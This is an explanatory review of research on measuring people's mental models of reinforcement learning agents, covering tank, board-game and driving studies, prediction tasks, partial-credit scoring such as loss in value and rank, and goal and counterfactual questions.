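# Measuring human mental models of reinforcement learning agents

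## What it means to understand a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. People who watch an RL agent, or read an explanation of it, form a mental model, an internal picture of how the agent works that they use to explain its behaviour and predict what it will do. Researchers who measure these mental models study what they contain and how well they match the agent. Most of this work comes from explainable AI, the field that develops ways to make AI decisions understandable to people. Developers who debug an agent and people who work beside one need an accurate mental model of it, so explanations have to be tested to see whether they provide one.

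### A tank and four quadrants

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, built a game small enough to show every part of an RL agent. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point, the tank must attack one of the objects around it, which include both enemies and friends. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. Large forts have more health and do more damage than small ones. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The game ends when the tank is destroyed, and the agent keeps its score.

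The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a decision point, consisting of each object's location, type, side and health. An *action* is the choice of an object to attack. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* assigns the agent points during training and so defines its goal. Here it covers six types of event, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a friendly fort.

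On the first map the tank can attack a large enemy fort, a small enemy fort or either of two friends. The large fort may bring more points. The small one does less harm, so a tank that attacks it may live longer and earn more later. The agent settles such trade-offs with *action values*, or Q-values: for each action, an estimate of the total future reward that will follow. The total discounts later rewards by a factor γ,

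r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and Anderson and colleagues set γ to 0.9. A reward of 100 therefore counts as 100 if it follows the action at once, 90 if it comes one decision later and 81 if it comes two later. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the large fort has a Q-value of 150 and the small fort 170. The agent attacks the small fort, even if the large one would pay more on this turn, because its policy after training is to take the action with the highest Q-value. After 30,000 training games the agent chose well in most situations.

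### What a mental model is

The idea of a mental model comes from psychology and is much older than explainable AI. According to the overview *What are mental models?*, Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Philip Johnson-Laird later based a theory of reasoning on such models. In *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), he writes that people reason by imagining the possibilities that fit what they perceive, remember or take as given, rather than by applying formal rules like those of logic. Someone predicting the tank's next move in this way would picture the attack on the large fort and the damage that follows, and compare that with the alternative.

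Norman's older account, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), is more useful for machines. It distinguishes four things: the system a person is using, t; an accurate and complete description of that system by a designer or scientist, C(t); the user's own mental model of it, M(t); and the scientist's conception of the user's model, C(M(t)). In the tank study, t is the trained agent, C(t) is the researchers' account of it, and M(t) is whatever the participant believes about it. Every score in this field is a C(M(t)), a researcher's model of a participant's mental model.

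Norman watched people use pocket calculators and found their models incomplete, unstable and easily confused with their models of similar devices. Many users pressed the clear key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. They often knew the extra presses were unnecessary, but using one rule for every calculator saved them from remembering the differences. Norman thought a mental model has to be functional but usually is not technically accurate. This matters for testing because a person can get good results from a machine while holding false beliefs about it. Norman also noted that people often doubt knowledge that is complete and correct.

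### Four things a person may know

"Understanding the agent" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a test of one may be a poor measure of another. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, defined mental models by what they let people do: describe why a system exists and what it looks like, explain how it operates and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. Leaving out appearance, this definition gives three things a person may know about an RL agent: its next action, its goal, and the process that produces its choices. A person may also know the circumstances in which the agent fails. Anderson and colleagues asked participants about these directly ("Under what circumstances is the agent likely to make a bad choice?"), and a user deciding when to step in may need this knowledge most.

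In the tank game, a participant can have one kind of understanding without another. One who believes that the tank always attacks the biggest enemy may predict many of its moves without knowing that it weighs future points against present ones. Another may know that the goal is the highest score but be unable to say whether the tank will attack the large or the small fort next, because that depends on estimates the participant cannot see. A third may correctly describe the process as a comparison of expected future rewards without knowing where the tank's estimates are wrong.

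Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make similar distinctions. They treat next action and goal as separate things to test, and they add the sub-goal, which is what the agent is trying to do over the next handful of actions, and the counterfactual, which is what would have to change in the state for the agent to act differently. Counterfactual questions mostly test a participant's understanding of the process. If a participant says that the tank would switch targets once the large fort was nearly destroyed, the researcher learns something about the rule the participant has in mind.

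### Why people are harder to test on an agent than on a classifier

Explainable AI developed largely around classifiers, programs that sort an input such as a photograph into one of several categories. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) observe in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that classifiers and reinforcement learning agents are alike at a high level, because both take in a set of features and output a single answer. A researcher can show someone one map, ask which object the tank will attack and grade the reply, much as with a photograph, but the similarity does not go much further.

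Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, so a researcher who draws test cases from the same kind of data knows both what the classifier answers and what it should answer. RL has no labels giving the correct action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who finds out that falling is bad but is never told that the correct handlebar angle was 7 degrees. A researcher can run the tank's policy and see which fort it attacks, but whether that was the right fort depends on everything that happens afterwards. The researcher can therefore score a participant's prediction of the next action, but may not be able to score an answer about the agent's mistakes. Participants who are good at the game can also get predictions wrong by choosing the best move, because they are modelling the task instead of the agent, which sometimes errs.

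An agent's actions can also be hard to understand when they are separated in time from their causes or rewards. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an important action may carry no positive reward of its own, because learning passes the reward for an outcome back to the states and actions that led to it. A participant who judges each attack by the points it brings will misread an agent that is saving its health. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that has to take a key to the lock of the same colour. It turns right because it picked up the blue key some time ago and the blue lock is to the right. The cause of the turn is partly in the past and partly in the future, so the features of a single moment may not reveal it.

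The agent may also not be doing what its designers meant it to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, even though the reward function had been correct throughout.

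A person who has watched this agent might say its goal is to "get to the right-hand end", which describes its behaviour, or to "collect the coin", which describes its reward function. A test that scores answers against the reward function will mark the first answer wrong, although it reflects better observation of the agent. Even the researchers could not identify the goal from the behaviour alone, because the agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. They ran further experiments before settling on "move right".

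The problem occurs in more than one game. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. Some agents had one target and others had two in succession. The agents were then offered pairs of objects in 276 new settings. Scores fitted to part of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents had coherent preferences that an observer could know. But preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, so an observer who knew only the latest target would have predicted some of the choices wrongly.

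### From answers to a mental model

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do and say. Rouse and Morris were sceptical about how far this can go. A researcher can assume a model, compute how a person holding it would perform, and find that real people perform that way. This match does not prove that people hold that model, because an unlimited number of imperfect models could produce much the same performance. People's own accounts can also be inaccurate. Putting a spatial image into words can distort it, and in studies that Rouse and Morris cite, process control operators described what they would do and then did something else. Rouse and Morris thought that combining methods would help, but that the chance of capturing a whole mental model was remote.

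*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of measurement methods by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, is more hopeful. It reports a consensus that researchers can infer mental models from empirical evidence, and holds that people can express their understanding if the procedure gives them enough support. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Evaluating an explanation rarely requires the whole model, only evidence about particular beliefs. The review's catalogue of elicitation methods, the procedures that get a person to reveal a mental model, is the standard starting point:

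| Method | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud problem solving | Voices thoughts while doing a task | Transcripts take long to analyse |
| Think-aloud with questions | Does the same while answering a researcher's questions | Depends on the questioner's skill |
| Task reflection | Describes the reasoning after the task, sometimes over a replay | People can overestimate their understanding |
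| Structured interview | Answers prepared questions about the task | Depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by similarity | Reveals little about events and processes |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation or diagram closest to their own belief | People can overestimate their understanding |
| Self-explanation, or teach-back | Explains the system in their own words | As for task reflection |
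| Glitch detector | Points out what seems wrong in an explanation | Researchers have to build in the errors |
| Prediction task | Says what the system will do in test cases, and why | Needs a clear reason for the choice of cases |
| Diagramming | Draws the concepts, events and relations | Can take time |
| ShadowBox | Judges an explanation, then compares notes with an expert's | May not bring out the whole model |

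The review recommends using more than one of these tasks in any study, because performance on one may not match performance on another. Anderson and colleagues followed this advice in their 124-person study of the tank game by combining predictions with written descriptions.

### What a good test needs

Scoring an answer requires a *ground truth*, the known fact about the agent against which the researcher compares it. This is easy to get for the next action by running the policy, but it is a matter of judgement for the agent's decision process. Anderson and colleagues used four concepts that the designers wanted the agent to follow: act consistently, maximise the score, attack foes and not friends, and prefer large, healthy targets. The CoinRun example gives reason to check whether a trained policy actually follows any such list of intentions. Ground truth is even harder to establish for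 sub-goals, and Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal.

*Reliability* is how consistently an instrument scores the same underlying state. If two researchers read one participant's description of the tank and give it different marks, the score depends partly on who read it. Researchers check this by having two people code the same answers independently and reporting how often they agree. For questionnaires, the usual check is internal consistency, which is whether scores on items meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together.

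A reliable instrument can still measure the wrong thing. An instrument has *validity* if it measures what its makers say it measures, and Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguish several forms in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. An item has face validity if it plainly refers to the thing being measured. Construct validity depends on how well an instrument fits an accepted theory and covers the different sides of the concept. An instrument has discriminant validity, as they use the term, if it separates cases that ought to differ, such as good and poor explanations. The statement "I understand how the tank chooses its target", rated on a five-point scale of agreement, has face validity as a measure of how well people feel they understand. Only a comparison with another test can show whether it also measures how well they do understand.

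The difficulty of a question also matters. On the tank's first map, a participant who clicks at random among the four objects will be right a quarter of the time, and one who knows only that the tank attacks enemies will be right half the time. If a map had only one enemy, nearly everyone would answer correctly, and the question would not distinguish a group that had seen an explanation from a group that had not. This is a *ceiling effect*. In a *floor effect*, nearly everyone fails, for example because the agent makes a blunder that no sensible person would expect. Gyevnar and Towers list ease of guessing among the drawbacks of next-action questions.

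### The hypothesis under test

Much of the work on explanations rests on a hypothesis from Hoffman and colleagues. They propose that good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. By satisfaction they mean the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. If the hypothesis is right, a short questionnaire about satisfaction could capture much of what the slower methods in the table measure.

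The 2023 review warns that people may report satisfaction with an explanation even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on ratings alone, without testing whether it serves its purpose or trying it on its intended audience.

Some recent studies collect both task performance and ratings from participants. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which tested summaries of how teams of agents behave, set out better question-answering and higher ratings as separate hypotheses. *ReShap* (2026) has participants work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy and, in another task, rate their trust in agents on a five-point scale. Testing whether satisfaction tracks accuracy requires both measures, but researchers also have to compare them person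 by person, because an explanation could raise the average of each while the most satisfied participants were no more accurate than the rest.

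## Predicting the agent's next action

Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do next. In the prediction task, the researcher stops the agent just before it acts, asks a participant for a prediction, and compares it with the action the policy then takes. The comparison is easy, but scoring a set of answers and interpreting a good score are harder.

### How the task runs

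Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, ran a fairly complete version of the prediction task. Their 69 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, began with a 25-minute tutorial on an enlarged tic-tac-toe and a few practice moves, so that misunderstanding the game would not lower their scores. They then watched two agents play three games, with explanations of one agent's moves beside the board. Before that agent moved, participants predicted which square it would take, explained why, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. After seeing the move, they said whether the agent's reasoning had a flaw and what they would change.

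The researcher has to decide which states to ask about. Hamid and colleagues asked about states in the order of play. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* instead used four eight-second clips of a simulated self-driving car, which covered different kinds of behaviour, such as overtaking on the left. Following the order of play is closer to how people normally encounter an agent, but neighbouring states are related. A participant who misunderstands the agent's plan may get several predictions wrong for the same reason, so 17 predictions from three games provide less information than 17 predictions about unrelated situations would.

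Once the game has stopped, participants may review earlier play but must not see what happens next. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) let people rewind a board game while deciding on a prediction, but disabled the button for stepping forward. The explanation must not reveal the next action either. Gyevnar and Towers consider this restriction a drawback of the method, because some explanations need to mention the next action to be useful.

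A confidence rating is worth collecting because confidence can rise while accuracy barely moves, as it did when people predicted a language model's answers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). The driving study built confidence into the score itself. Its 231 participants answered the same four questions before and after reading an explanation of the car's policy, and the researchers calculated

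score = Σ (c_after × δ_after) − Σ (c_before × δ_before)

where δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). A participant who is wrong and slightly confident before the explanation (−0.4), then right and very confident after it (+0.8), gains 1.2 on that question. But a participant who is right both times also gains 0.4 by moving from slightly to very confident. The score mixes better prediction with greater assurance, so it helps that the researchers also reported plain counts of correct answers. On those counts, people who read the policy as a decision tree got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions right than people who read it as text.

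A participant's written reason for a prediction helps to tell understanding from a lucky guess. It also helps to identify people who are not trying. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, dropped participants whose reasons were gibberish or only a word or two long. Some researchers also time the answers. Gyevnar and Towers describe response time as easy to measure but very noisy. Koujalgi and colleagues left it out because they thought it would penalise people who like to take in all the information before they decide.

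Participants who see the agent's action after each prediction keep learning during the test. In the tank study, participants saw both the agent's decision and the explanation of it after each of their 14 predictions. Scores from such a test partly reflect how fast people learn, so they are not comparable with scores from a test that reveals nothing, which measures the mental model people arrived with. Either kind of test may suit a study's needs.

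### Free choice, multiple choice and guessing

The agent in the tank game had only four actions, so participants could choose among all of them. Madumal and colleagues used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. It has far too many possible actions to list, so they asked a multiple-choice question instead. They split 120 people evenly among four conditions. Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions, then watched five clips and, in the conditions with explanations, asked why the agent had or had not taken a given action.

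Participants then took a test of eight tasks. In each, they watched a ten-second clip and picked the agent's next action from three options, one of which was "I don't know". Four tasks involved a chain of causes that participants had already seen, but with different numbers. The other four showed new behaviour, which participants had to predict by combining chains from different training examples. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

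Guessing at random between the two real actions earns an expected 1 point per task, or 8 in total, and answering "I don't know" every time also earns 8. Participants given the main causal explanations averaged 10.90 points, those given a more detailed version 10.20, those given explanations that only named relevant variables 8.97, and those given no explanation 8.53. The groups differed significantly (p = .003), with the main causal group outperforming both the variable-naming group and the no-explanation group. Participants without an explanation scored barely above the level of guessing, although they had watched the agent play.

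Participants rarely chose "I don't know", so giving that answer no points lowers the group averages by at most 0.1. With that scoring, the main causal group averaged about 5.5 correct tasks out of eight and the group without explanations about 4.2, so the explanations added a little over one correct answer.

A percentage means little until one allows for guessing. If a question has m options, a guesser is right 1/m of the time, and a common correction for a proportion correct c is

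(c − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Correcting for guessing between two actions lowers the causal group's score from 68% to 36%, and the score of the group without explanations from 53% to 6%. With four possible actions, 68% would become 57%. The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess each action equally often, which they rarely do.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave 90 people a choice of three actions or "I don't know", so someone guessing among the actions would be right a third of the time. Without any explanation, participants were right 38% of the time in a battle scenario and 62% of the time in a rescue scenario. The researchers acknowledge that common sense about such situations may have affected the answers. A group that sees no explanation is therefore a better baseline than the chance rate of 1/m, where m is the number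 of actions.

The difficulty of the question also depends on the wrong options. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering a subset of actions when there are too many to list, but researchers then have to choose which actions to include. Nearly everyone will answer correctly if the wrong options are moves that no sensible agent would make, while options almost as good as the right one will leave nearly everyone guessing.

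Researchers can make the question harder by asking about several actions at once. Participants in the driving study had to predict combinations such as "move right and speed up". In *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), eight experienced strategy game players predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got 8 out of 8 right when they could see a causal graph of the situation, and 4 out of 8 when they instead saw earlier states and a list of influential features. Even if all 16 answers were independent, an exact test would put this difference at about p = .08, and *CausalXRL* describes the study as exploratory.

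### When a wrong answer is nearly right

Most studies still count correct answers, as *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* did in 2025. This works acceptably with two or three options, but as the number of actions grows, even a well-informed person has more ways to be slightly wrong. One version of StarCraft allows about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step. Counting correct answers gives a participant zero for naming either the agent's second choice or its worst.

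Koujalgi and colleagues showed how poorly people can predict an agent's next action in a much smaller setting. They used a game in which a player needs four in a row to win on a 9 by 4 board, which gives 36 squares to choose from. The paper also gives the number of actions as 144, apparently by multiplying the 36 squares by the four in a row, but a move is only a choice of square. The agent used a neural network to estimate the chances of winning, losing and drawing for each square. The value of a square was the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

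The researchers assigned 86 people who did not study computer science to eight groups. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw different combinations of three displays: the values of all squares over time, the same values laid out on the board, and the values sorted from best to worst. Participants watched the agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in another game.

Of the 86 participants, ten got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. After the opening moves 34 squares were free, so random clicking would have produced two or three correct answers, and participants did no better than that on the second and third predictions. They were clearly not clicking at random, though, because 61.6% chose G3 on the second prediction, which was among the agent's four favourites, and 44.2% chose E2 on the third. The agent took G2 on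 the third and won with E2 on the fourth, so many participants had apparently seen the winning line but got the order wrong.

Right-or-wrong scoring discards all of this. With scores at the floor on three questions and at the ceiling on one, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

### Partial credit

Koujalgi and colleagues proposed to grade wrong answers by the agent's own estimates. An agent that compares actions before it chooses has already put a number on each of them, so the researcher can look up how close the participant's choice came. Let â be the action the agent took, aᵢ the action that participant i predicted, V(a) the agent's value for an action and R(a) its rank, with 1 for the highest value. *Loss in value* is

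LV = V(â) − V(aᵢ)

and *loss in rank* is

LR = R(aᵢ) − R(â)

(The paper prints the second formula the other way round, which would make the losses negative, but its worked example treats them as positive.)

At the first decision in the tank game, the Q-values of the four quadrants were 31, −28, −284 and −313. The agent attacked the quadrant worth 31.

| Participant predicts the quadrant worth | Right or wrong | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
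|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| −28 | Wrong | 59 | 1 |
| −284 | Wrong | 315 | 2 |
| −313 | Wrong | 344 | 3 |

The step from the second action to the third counts the same as any other in loss in rank, but it is by far the largest in loss in value, as one would expect if the last two quadrants held friends. Loss in value also separates close calls from clearer ones. On the board game's first prediction, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second-best at 0.2009. On the second, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Someone who picked the second-best square has a loss in rank of 1 both times, but a loss in value of 0.0109 the first time and 0.0427 the second.

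Ranks have an advantage when values have no natural meaning or differ greatly in scale between states. In the tank game, values ran from −366 to 53. If a researcher adds up losses in value over a session, the total depends mostly on a few bad mistakes. One prediction that the tank will attack the quadrant worth −284 adds more to the total than five predictions of the quadrant worth −28.

The graded version, *discretised loss in rank*, converts ranks into letter grades. On the 36-square board, a prediction among the agent's top four squares earned an A, ranks 5 to 8 earned a B, and so on down to an F for ranks below 16th. Grades are easy to read, but their boundaries are arbitrary, since the fourth and fifth squares may be nearly equal in value. On the second and third predictions, so many people earned high grades that a ceiling effect replaced the floor effect, and the questions still did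 not distinguish the groups.

The last measure, *modified rank-biased overlap* (mRBO), scores a group of people together. The researcher ranks the actions by how many participants predicted each one, drops those with no votes, and compares this list, S, with the agent's own ranking, T. If S is the shorter list, k is the length of T, and S_d and T_d are the first d entries of each, then

mRBO = pᵏ × |S ∩ T| / |S| + ((1 − p) / p) × Σ pᵈ × |S_d ∩ T_d| / min(|S|, d)

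where the sum runs from d = 1 to k. The vertical bars count the entries, so each fraction is the share of the group's list that also appears in the agent's. The constant p, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the top of the list carries. Identical rankings score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

Koujalgi and colleagues modified an existing scoring formula because it gave a group that was unanimous and correct on the fourth prediction a lower score (0.57) than a group with some votes for the agent's third choice (0.65). Under the new formula, the first group scores 1 and the second scores 0.955.

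The new formula can give high scores to groups that are unanimously wrong. If everyone in a group votes for the action that the agent ranks r-th, the group scores p^(r−1). With p at 0.9, which fits the scores in the paper, a group that unanimously picks the agent's second choice scores 0.9. In a game with four actions, a group that unanimously picks the worst one scores 0.73. The measure also gives only one score per group, so there is no spread of individual scores to test. And a group's second most popular prediction may not be what any member thinks is the agent's second choice.

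All four measures need an agent that gives its possible actions numerical scores. Loss in value needs scores only for the action taken and the action predicted, but a ranking needs them for every action, which can be impractical or impossible when there are very many. If the agent outputs only its chosen action, a researcher can record only whether the prediction was right. Koujalgi and colleagues suggest grouping actions in large environments, but researchers must judge which actions belong together. In basketball, they could group all jump shots because they look alike, or all two-point attempts because they lead to the same result.

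### One significant difference

Koujalgi and colleagues rescored the board game by loss in rank, which is how many places the predicted square ranked below the agent's choice. On the first prediction, the eight groups differed significantly (p = .042). The group that saw values both on the board and sorted from best to worst had an average loss of 15.4 places, while the other groups averaged between 5.1 and 10.6.

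This result is weak evidence because the study allowed ten possible comparisons. It had two main new measures, each available for four separate predictions and for all four combined. If no group really differed and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 40%. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but even a standard correction for the four predictions alone would require a p-value below .0125.

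The significance disappeared when the researchers removed the unusual group (p = .68), but this would also happen if the group were a chance outlier. The other groups' results are a further reason for doubt. Average losses were about 7 places for people who saw either of the two displays alone, and 6.8 for people who saw both with the third display. It would be strange if the two displays misled people only when shown together without the third.

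In their conclusion, Koujalgi and colleagues treat the result as a real difference that the old scoring had missed. Elsewhere they are more cautious, noting that they went from zero significant differences to one and that it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough. They also separate two sources of floor and ceiling effects. An artificial floor comes from giving no credit for near misses, and better scoring can remove it. A real floor occurs when participants all give the same answer, as when the agent has an obvious winning move, so no scoring rule can find a difference between them.

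Their reanalysis of the tank game found no significant differences between types of explanation. The original study, which scored predictions as right or wrong, had also found none between its four groups: one with no explanation, one with bars showing how each type of reward contributed to a Q-value, one with maps highlighting what most affected the Q-values, and one with both. The reanalysis gave partial credit, but the groups still did not differ significantly in loss in rank (p = .59) or loss in value (p = .87). When the researchers modeled the losses using the features of each state and the type of explanation, the selection procedure discarded the type of explanation first. Under mRBO, the group with both explanations ranked first or tied for first on 10 of the 14 decisions, compared with 8 for the group with no explanation.

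The tank game has only four actions, so right-or-wrong scoring loses less detail than it would in a game with more. The scoring therefore probably did not hide an effect of the explanations. This null result suggests that either the explanations did little to help people predict the agent's actions, or these 14 decisions were poorly suited to detecting an improvement.

### Six differences instead of one

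The best evidence for partial credit comes from the enlarged tic-tac-toe game. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 69 participants' data, examining each of the 17 predictions separately. The original explanations had been used by 34 participants, and the other 35 had used a set redesigned for a wider range of problem-solving styles. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the groups only on the last prediction, while scoring by loss in value showed visible differences on six.

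"Visible" means that the researchers could see the difference in a chart, and among 17 charts a few will look different by chance. The finding is more convincing because they then found a cause. The redesigned version included a list of the five moves that the agent had scored highest on its previous turn, and over a third of the people who had this list commented on how useful it was. On three of the six predictions, the game was still heading in the same direction, so an entry from the list was usually a good answer. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and the list was out of date. For those predictions, people with the redesigned version chose an outdated entry significantly more often than people who had never seen the list.

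An average over all 17 predictions would have hidden this, because the same feature helped in some states and hurt in others. The researchers used the finer score to identify which states to examine, and could check their explanation against the squares people had chosen. They could have examined those choices without calculating any loss, but right-or-wrong scoring would have given them little reason to examine those six states.

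When scored by loss in value, women's predictions were also significantly closer than men's to the agent's choices in both versions, a difference that right-or-wrong scoring had not shown. Hamid and colleagues also divided the participants by problem-solving style, and again found more differences with loss in value. Each division adds comparisons, so these results are better treated as leads for a new study than as findings.

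The study used the absolute size of the loss because the agent sometimes took a square that it had not scored highest, which makes the ordinary loss negative for anyone who predicted a higher-scoring one. With absolute values, a participant who named a square that scored higher than the agent's choice gets the same penalty as one who named a square that scored lower by the same amount. That makes sense in a test of prediction, since both were wrong about what the agent would do. But the participant who named the higher-scoring square may have understood what the agent values and missed only its occasional lapses.

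### Right answers without understanding

Predicting the agent's action in an easy state tests knowledge of the game more than knowledge of the agent. On the board game's fourth prediction, a player who knew the rules could see the winning move, so a correct answer could not show whether an explanation had taught them anything about the agent.

Participants can also copy the answer from the explanation. Those who picked from the list of five moves often had a small loss in value, and while the list was up to date, they scored like people who understood the agent very well. The states where the list was out of date served as an accidental control. Researchers can add such a control deliberately by hiding the display for some predictions, or by including states where the most obvious reading of it gives the wrong answer.

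Near-ties cause the opposite problem, because people who understand the agent get them wrong. If two squares are almost equal in value, a tiny difference in the agent's estimates decides which it takes, and no reasonable mental model would include that difference. Loss in value handles near-ties well, but it helps less when the agent acts partly at random. Koujalgi and colleagues needed about a dozen agents of different strength and created them with a method that adds randomness. Some participants seem to have given up on predicting the test agent's moves because they thought it was moving randomly. When an agent chooses at random among several actions, a single observed move is only one sample from its policy, so a person who correctly expects one action 60% of the time and another 40% of the time will often be marked wrong.

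The hardest problem is that people may predict what they would do themselves. One participant in the board-game study supported a prediction mainly by saying that it might be a good move. Another found it difficult to "think like agent Sky", the agent in the test. A similar problem was expected in the driving study, since most people already have a view of how to drive "properly" on a highway. Participants in that study therefore answered the questions once before the explanation, to provide a baseline that included such views. The weakness of this design is that some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice.

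If a person would choose the same action as the agent, a researcher cannot tell from a correct prediction whether the person understands the agent or only the task. To tell these apart, researchers need states where the two choices differ, which they could find by asking one group what they would do and another group what the agent will do, then comparing the answers. States where the agent makes a mistake are especially useful, provided the mistake follows a pattern people could have learned.

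Partial credit can make this problem worse. Loss in value measures how much worse the predicted action is than the agent's own, by the agent's estimates. If the agent plays well, those estimates are a fair guide to which moves are good, so anyone who plays well will have a small loss even without thinking about the agent. This score may therefore reward skill at the game more than right-or-wrong scoring does, because it gives credit for every good move, not only the one the agent made. A group that happens to contain stronger players could then appear to have better explanations.

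In one of its three scenarios, where a person and an agent built something together, *Distal Explanations* openly replaced "What will the agent do next?" with "What would you do next?" An answer counted as correct if it best supported the agent. Participants were right 81% of the time with the new type of explanation, which mentions a later action that the current one makes possible, and 50% of the time with ordinary causal explanations. In the two scenarios that asked for a prediction, the new explanations did not significantly outperform the causal ones. Their clearest advantage is thus in helping people act alongside an agent. This may matter more to a user than prediction does, but a person can choose a helpful action without being able to say what the agent will do.

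Even accurate predictions cover only a short stretch of behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers point out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a researcher could examine hundreds of single steps without learning much about the agent's larger plan.

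## Identifying the agent's goal, priorities and counterfactual behaviour

A person can predict most of an agent's moves without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. *RACCER* (2023) tested both kinds of knowledge in the same people. The study used two agents that play a game on a 5 by 5 grid, where the player has to shoot a dragon and can chop down trees and walls that block the way. One agent takes longer routes to keep its penalties low. The other finishes as fast as it can whatever the penalty, so it chops through walls that the first agent walks around. For each agent, 121 participants studied ten moves with explanations, then predicted the action in ten new states without explanations. The group given one type of explanation was right 71% of the time, and the group given another type was right 76% of the time. The researchers then asked participants which agent they would choose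 to keep penalties low and which to finish quickly. The first group chose correctly 59% of the time and the second 53%, while guessing would give 50%.

The group that predicted better was therefore no better at telling the agents apart. This can happen because the two agents often act alike. Both should take a clear shot at the dragon, and a participant can predict this without knowing how the agents' priorities differ. The difference is clearest when a wall is in the way. Such conflicts reveal an agent's goal, but a set of next-action questions may include few of them.

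### Four alternatives to next-action questions

Gyevnar and Towers describe four other measures and illustrate them with a small grid world. Villagers farm the land, skeletons try to kill everyone else, and soldiers protect the villagers. The RL agent controls one of the soldiers.

| Measure | What researchers prepare | What participants answer | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Several agents, each trained on a different reward function | Which goal on a list the agent is pursuing, such as "protect the villager" or "only kill skeletons" | The goal that matches the agent's reward function |
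| Sub-goal | One agent, and states that researchers have labelled by hand | What the agent is trying to do next, such as "go over the nearest bridge" | The researchers' label |
| Counterfactual | One agent | Which change to the state would alter the agent's action | Any change after which the policy acts differently |
| Response time | A timer, added to one of the other questions | The same question | Nothing; a shorter time suggests that the explanation is easier to use |

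For the goal, sub-goal and counterfactual questions, participants see a game state and an explanation of the agent's decision, then choose an answer from a list. For the counterfactual question, they could also edit the state in an interactive version of the game.

A counterfactual question asks the participant to change the original state s into a state s′ in which the policy π chooses either any different action, so that π(s′) ≠ π(s), or a specified one. In the example, moving the villager three tiles closer to the soldier lets the soldier attack the nearest skeleton instead of heading north. Scoring an answer is easy because the researcher only has to run the policy on s′. Scoring takes much more computation if the question asks for the smallest change that works. In a state with 100 features that can each be on or off, the researcher has to rule out 100 single changes and 4,950 pairs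 to confirm that a change to three features is the smallest possible. The question is also a poor test of counterfactual explanations because they often contain the answer.

Response time is meant to measure how much effort an explanation demands, but it does little to predict whether the answer will be right. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) timed people's answers and found that right and wrong ones took about equally long for three of the four explanations.

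A more basic problem with sub-goals is that the same movement fits several descriptions. The soldier that walks north is crossing a bridge, approaching a skeleton and protecting a villager. A researcher who labels the state "cross the bridge" will mark down a participant who answers "reach the villager", even though both may expect the same behaviour. Having several people label the states would show how far they agree, but they could agree on a description that doesn't correspond to anything in the agent.

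### Where the right answer comes from

Goal questions avoid hand labelling by training several agents in one environment on different reward functions. The researcher knows which function trained each agent, so there is a key to mark the answers against. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway. Each earned points for three kinds of behaviour and lost 3 points for a crash:

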